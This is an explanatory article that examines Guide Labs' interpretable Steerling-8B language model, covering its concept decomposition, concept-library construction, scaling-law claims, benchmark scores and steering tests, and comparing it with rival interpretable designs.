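Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable AI models, claims that every word a language model writes can be traced to named concepts with little loss of capability. Its example is Steerling-8B, an 8.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. The company published its evidence in June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The part that handles concepts makes up only 4% of the model's parameters. The trade-off is small largely because the concepts describe only the last step of the calculation. The earlier layers are as hard to interpret as those of any other model.

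### How a word's score divides among concepts

The last layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text around one position. Steerling-8B's has 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies them by a set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the sum is that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

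- *k* is the contribution of 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training.
- *u* is the contribution of 101,196 unknown concepts, which form during training and have no names.
- *ε* is the residual, meaning whatever the concepts leave out.

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept's contribution to the hidden state is its activation times its direction. Because a token's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, the score can be split by concept in the same way.

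Suppose the model has to continue "The bank turned down her application for a". With invented numbers, the scores for two possible words might be:

| Part of the hidden state | Activation | Score for "loan" | Score for "visa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: consumer lending | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = +3.6 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Known concept: immigration law | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.2 × 5 = +1.0 |
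| An unknown concept | 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 = +2.4 | 0.8 × 3 = +2.4 |
| Residual | – | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| **Total** | | **7.0** | **4.0** |

A lead of 3 points makes "loan" about 20 times (*e*³) as likely as "visa". The lending concept contributes 4.5 points, more than the whole lead. The unknown concept raises both words' scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

The parts always add up because the residual is defined as the hidden state minus everything else. If the model wrongly set the lending activation to 0.4, lending would contribute 1.6 points to "loan", the residual would rise to 3.2, and the total would still be 7.0. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state this way using any concepts. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the names are right.

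### Building the library

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so it built its own in several steps, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes:

1. It took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each.
2. A language model with 24 billion parameters tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced about 14 million different tags.
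3. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong together.
4. The language model scored how well each cluster held together, and Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 that scored poorly.
5. The language model named the remaining clusters, and the software merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts were left.

The final library also has a few labels for tone, for mentions of demographic groups and for safety-related topics. About 38% of the concepts belong to science and 8% to medicine.

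Guide Labs then trained a smaller network, with about 0.6 billion parameters, to assign concepts to any chunk, and ran it on 11 billion chunks (1.5 trillion tokens). A language model scored samples of the network's labels on a scale where 1 means the concept is absent and 3 means it is moderately present. The average score was 2.94, so many of the labels are only loosely right.

People found most of the names sensible. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and rated the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts. Neither test measured whether Steerling-8B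 activates the right concept when it writes.

### Training a model to use the labels

The labels apply to whole chunks, but the model needs an activation for every token. It is therefore trained to predict only whether a concept appears somewhere in the chunk. If the concept's activations on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the chance that at least one token expresses it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 78%. Training raises that figure if the chunk has the label and lowers it if not.

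Other parts of the training are meant to keep the split meaningful. One penalty pushes the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, so that little is left for the residual. Another discourages known and unknown concepts from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random, at first 10% of the time and later 30%, so that the model cannot depend on it completely.

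Guide Labs also had to guard against the kind of leakage found in image models. For much of the training, it often replaced the model's predicted activations with the true labels, which cannot carry hidden information. In a test on a smaller model, reducing these replacements to zero early on did not affect benchmark scores, but the match between the concepts' names and the words they promoted stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when half the replacements continued.

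### Does the penalty stay fixed?

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained four families of models: ordinary models that predict the next token, diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens, and a version of each with the concept module. For each of four compute budgets, it trained four to six sizes, from small models on a lot of text to large ones on less, and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could buy. It then fitted a line through the four results:

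lowest loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the compute, and a higher *b* means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Family | *b* without concepts | *b* with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls the cost a "small, fixed" offset that does not grow with scale. But the offset is in the exponent, and a fixed change in an exponent makes the gap in loss change with compute. If *b* were lower with concepts, the gap would widen. It is higher, so the fitted gap narrows. For next-token prediction, the ratio of the interpretable model's loss to the plain model's is proportional to

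*C*^(−0.070) / *C*^(−0.060) = *C*^(−0.010)

Increasing compute tenfold therefore multiplies the ratio by 10^(−0.010), or 0.977. If an interpretable model's loss started 5% higher, it would be 2.6% higher after a tenfold increase in compute and equal after about a 130-fold increase.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Guide Labs itself expects the interpretable models' exponents to be too steep. The concept library is the same size for every model, so it takes up the largest share of the smallest ones. In a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, the concept module makes up 89% of all parameters. As models grow, this share shrinks and the loss falls faster than usual. Once the module is only 1% of the model, shrinking its share further can reduce the loss very little.

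The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than Guide Labs describes. The budgets in its appendix run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a 50-fold range rather than three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its actual loss was 2.72. A straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25, while a formula that lets the loss level off came much closer, at 2.61.

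The better prediction shows that Guide Labs can forecast the loss of an interpretable model fairly well. It does not measure the penalty, because the company did not train a plain model of the same size on the same data. It also does not show how much more compute an interpretable model needs to reach the same loss, which would be the easiest figure to compare with other designs. The small experiments are good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but they do not establish whether the penalty at 8 billion parameters is zero, 10% or more.

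The concept labels also complicate the comparison, because they come from other language models and give the interpretable models information that the plain ones don't receive. As in Koh and colleagues' bird and knee experiments, a plain model trained to predict the same labels would be a fairer baseline.

### Counting the work of labelling

Guide Labs' compute figures include the concept module but leave out the labelling. A rough estimate of the missing part counts two operations per parameter for each token. The labelling network has 0.6 billion parameters and read 1.5 trillion tokens, which comes to

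2 × 0.6 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

This is a little over 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Tagging the first 44 million chunks with a much larger model probably added another percent or so. The omission therefore matters little for a model of this size, but it matters a lot for the small models in the scaling experiment, because labelling a token took nearly as much compute as training an 85-million-parameter model on it. Every model could reuse the same labels, however.

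The 4% figure for the concept module depends on the size of the concept library. Each known concept needs 4,096 weights to detect it and another 4,096 for its direction. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. At this width, one million known concepts would take 8.2 billion weights, about as many as all of Steerling-8B, unless the company compressed them as it already does the unknown concepts.

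### What the benchmarks can show

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of similar open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
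| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or 11%, below them, which matches the claim. After instruction training, the other five models average 45.4, and Steerling-8B's shortfall grows to 26%. Some individual differences are larger than these averages show. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the base version of Steerling-8B scored 46.4, while the four strongest models scored between 63.7 and 65.9.

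These results do not isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. More compute would have raised Steerling-8B's scores with or without them, so the comparison may make the penalty look too large. Mistakes unrelated to interpretability also hurt the model. Guide Labs masked too much of the text late in training, and the model's MMLU score fell until another 150 billion tokens of training reversed the drop. The original data also contained little mathematics and code. On the other hand, the models in the table are old. LLaMA2 dates from 2023, so beating it does not show that an interpretable model can match current ones.

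### How much of a prediction has a name?

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's predictions, or 89.3% after instruction training. This figure combines known and unknown concepts. For one token, it is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the score. In the example, the known concepts give "loan" 3.4 points, the unknown concept 2.4 and the residual 1.2. The measure would be 5.8/7.0, or 83%, although only 49% comes from concepts with names. Guide Labs does not publish the named share for Steerling-8B. One of its tests suggests that the unknown share is substantial. Compressing the directions of the unknown concepts, with no other change, lowered the measure from about 0.90 to 0.80.

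The measure can also be high when a token's whole score comes from the residual. If the known concepts added 5 points, the unknown ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the measure would be 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts' contributions would cancel out.

The residual is too important to drop, although Guide Labs calls it a "small correction term" on the model's download page. When the company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, the loss was clearly worse throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short text, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its lead over chance. Every prediction in that model passed through concepts, but many of those concepts still had no names.

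People can name unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including British spelling, the word for "you" in six languages, numbers written as words and broken text encoding. Several of these concern the form of the text, which the library mostly leaves out, rather than its subject matter. But people have to infer the names from examples, as they do for the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the names need the same checks.

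### Do the named concepts mean what they say?

To check the known concepts, Guide Labs took the words that each concept promotes most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. This is encouraging because the main training objective did not directly reward this match. But the same language model had helped write the tags and names, so its ratings may repeat any mistakes in them.

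Another published measure, Steerling-8B's error in predicting which concepts are present, is 0.002. This figure is little help in judging whether the model recognises the right concepts. Each chunk of text has only about eight labels out of a possible 33,732, so nearly all the correct answers are "no". A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 would also score about 0.002.

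Guide Labs found that all four of its interpretability measures improved with scale, including the overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better. It used small models to predict Steerling-8B's results. With the simpler of its two formulas, three predictions were close and the overlap was lower than predicted, at 1.55 instead of 2.16. The more detailed formula fitted the small models better but predicted an overlap of 0.62, so by that standard Steerling-8B did much worse than expected. Instruction training then raised the overlap to 2.86. The claim that larger models become easier to understand rests entirely on these measures, and nobody asked people to use the concepts to predict a model's output or find its mistakes.

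### The layers below

Knowing that "consumer lending" contributed 3.6 points to "loan" does not explain why the lending concept was active. That depends on Steerling-8B's 32 dense layers, which work as they do in an ordinary language model. If the model answers "56" to "What is 7 × 8?", its concepts might include multiplication and arithmetic, but they wouldn't show how it got the number. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

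Guide Labs' steering experiments suggest that the lower layers were not organised around the concepts. After the main training, Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers, which should make the model write about that concept. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. The main training had not included such changes, so Guide Labs trained the model to respond to them, using about 400 million tokens with a label on each token instead of each chunk.

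After the extra training, steering's score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the writing. Before that training, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 1.16. Guide Labs did not report a new prompting score for the improved model, so it is unclear whether steering now works better than prompting.

Integrated Gradients can also show which words of a prompt influenced Steerling-8B's answer. The method starts from a blank input, which most models never encounter in training. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask can represent a missing word in a form the training included. This is one of the reasons Guide Labs chose a diffusion model. It only partly solves the problem, because Integrated Gradients also needs inputs partway between a mask and a word, which training never includes.

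The third kind of explanation lists passages from the training data that resemble the output. Guide Labs says these passages did not necessarily cause the output.

### What outsiders have found

Guide Labs, which serves Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability sacrifices little performance. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 study of saliency maps that did not depend on a network's weights. In the company's pitch, *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse engineering finished models has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. The scaling paper is unusually frank about what went wrong in training, which makes it more credible, but its main measurements still need independent checks.

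Outsiders can test the finished model but cannot easily repeat the scaling experiment, because Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared Steerling-8B with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model from Alibaba, on a medical task. The researchers overrode Steerling-8B's concept activations to see whether this would correct its errors. Their overall conclusion, which covers several methods of this kind, is that the methods "cannot correct language model errors".

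This is a warning for anyone who hopes to repair a model by editing its concepts, but it is not a decisive test of Steerling-8B. The researchers changed the activations at the last step, whereas Guide Labs trained the model to respond to changes in earlier layers. They also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs counts only about 2,700 medical concepts, so the model may have lacked the ones the task needed.

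A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the separate concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. In one sense they do have an effect, because their contributions are part of the score. But the residual can make up for any error in them, as it did when the lending activation dropped to 0.4. The concepts matter causally only when something holds the residual fixed or removes it, as random dropping does during training. Finding out how often the concepts determine the answer therefore requires experiments, because the exact sum doesn't show it.

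### Earlier and rival designs

Other researchers have reported interpretable language models with little loss in performance, but their designs usually leave similar room for information that people can't interpret. In 2022, Anthropic tried softmax linear units, which let strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Its researchers could quickly make sense of about 60% of the neurons, up from 35%, with little or no loss in performance. They also saw signs that the change had made some other features harder to find.

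Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give every word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. People can inspect the vectors, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million, so it needed 37% more parameters.

Interpretable language models differ in what they make readable. Earlier concept-bottleneck language models used short lists of concepts for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, PRISM finds related training data about 500 times faster than methods that estimate each example's influence.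 MoE-X, from 2025, divides the network into many small experts and uses only a few neurons at a time. Its developers reported that it made better predictions than GPT-2 and that its neurons were easier to interpret than sparse-autoencoder features. All of these models are much smaller than Steerling-8B.

### Why 4% and 100-fold can both be true

Steerling-8B adds 4% to a model's parameters, while OpenAI's weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones. The two figures do not conflict, because the first is the overhead of adding named concepts and the second is the overhead of making most weights zero.

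| Design | What people can read | What they cannot read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | How concepts add up to each token's score | The 32 layers that activate the concepts, and the residual | 4% of parameters; compute penalty at full size not measured |
| ParityTransformer | The features that enter each MLP layer | Attention and the calculations inside each MLP layer | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
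| Weight-sparse transformer | Individual connections and small circuits throughout the model | Circuits too large to follow | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

OpenAI's researchers forced nearly every weight to zero, so the model had to learn a new way of doing the whole calculation, and it ran on chips that get little speedup from zeros. Guide Labs left the whole calculation in place and added a description in terms of named concepts at the end. A residual restores anything the concepts miss, so the finished model can still compute whatever a plain model of the same size can.

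The difference matters to someone investigating a mistake. If a bank's chatbot built on Steerling-8B wrongly told a customer that she needed a visa to borrow money, an engineer could see that the concept "immigration law" had raised the score of "visa", and could then suppress that concept. But the concepts do not describe the model's earlier layers, so the engineer would need to trace the calculation through those layers to find out why a question about a loan had activated "immigration law".

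In Guide Labs' own tests for Steerling-8B, the concept module reduced performance only slightly when the model kept the residual. Without the residual, the same kind of model performed clearly worse, even though it could still learn 101,196 concepts of its own. Guide Labs has not tested a model that must make every prediction from the named concepts alone.
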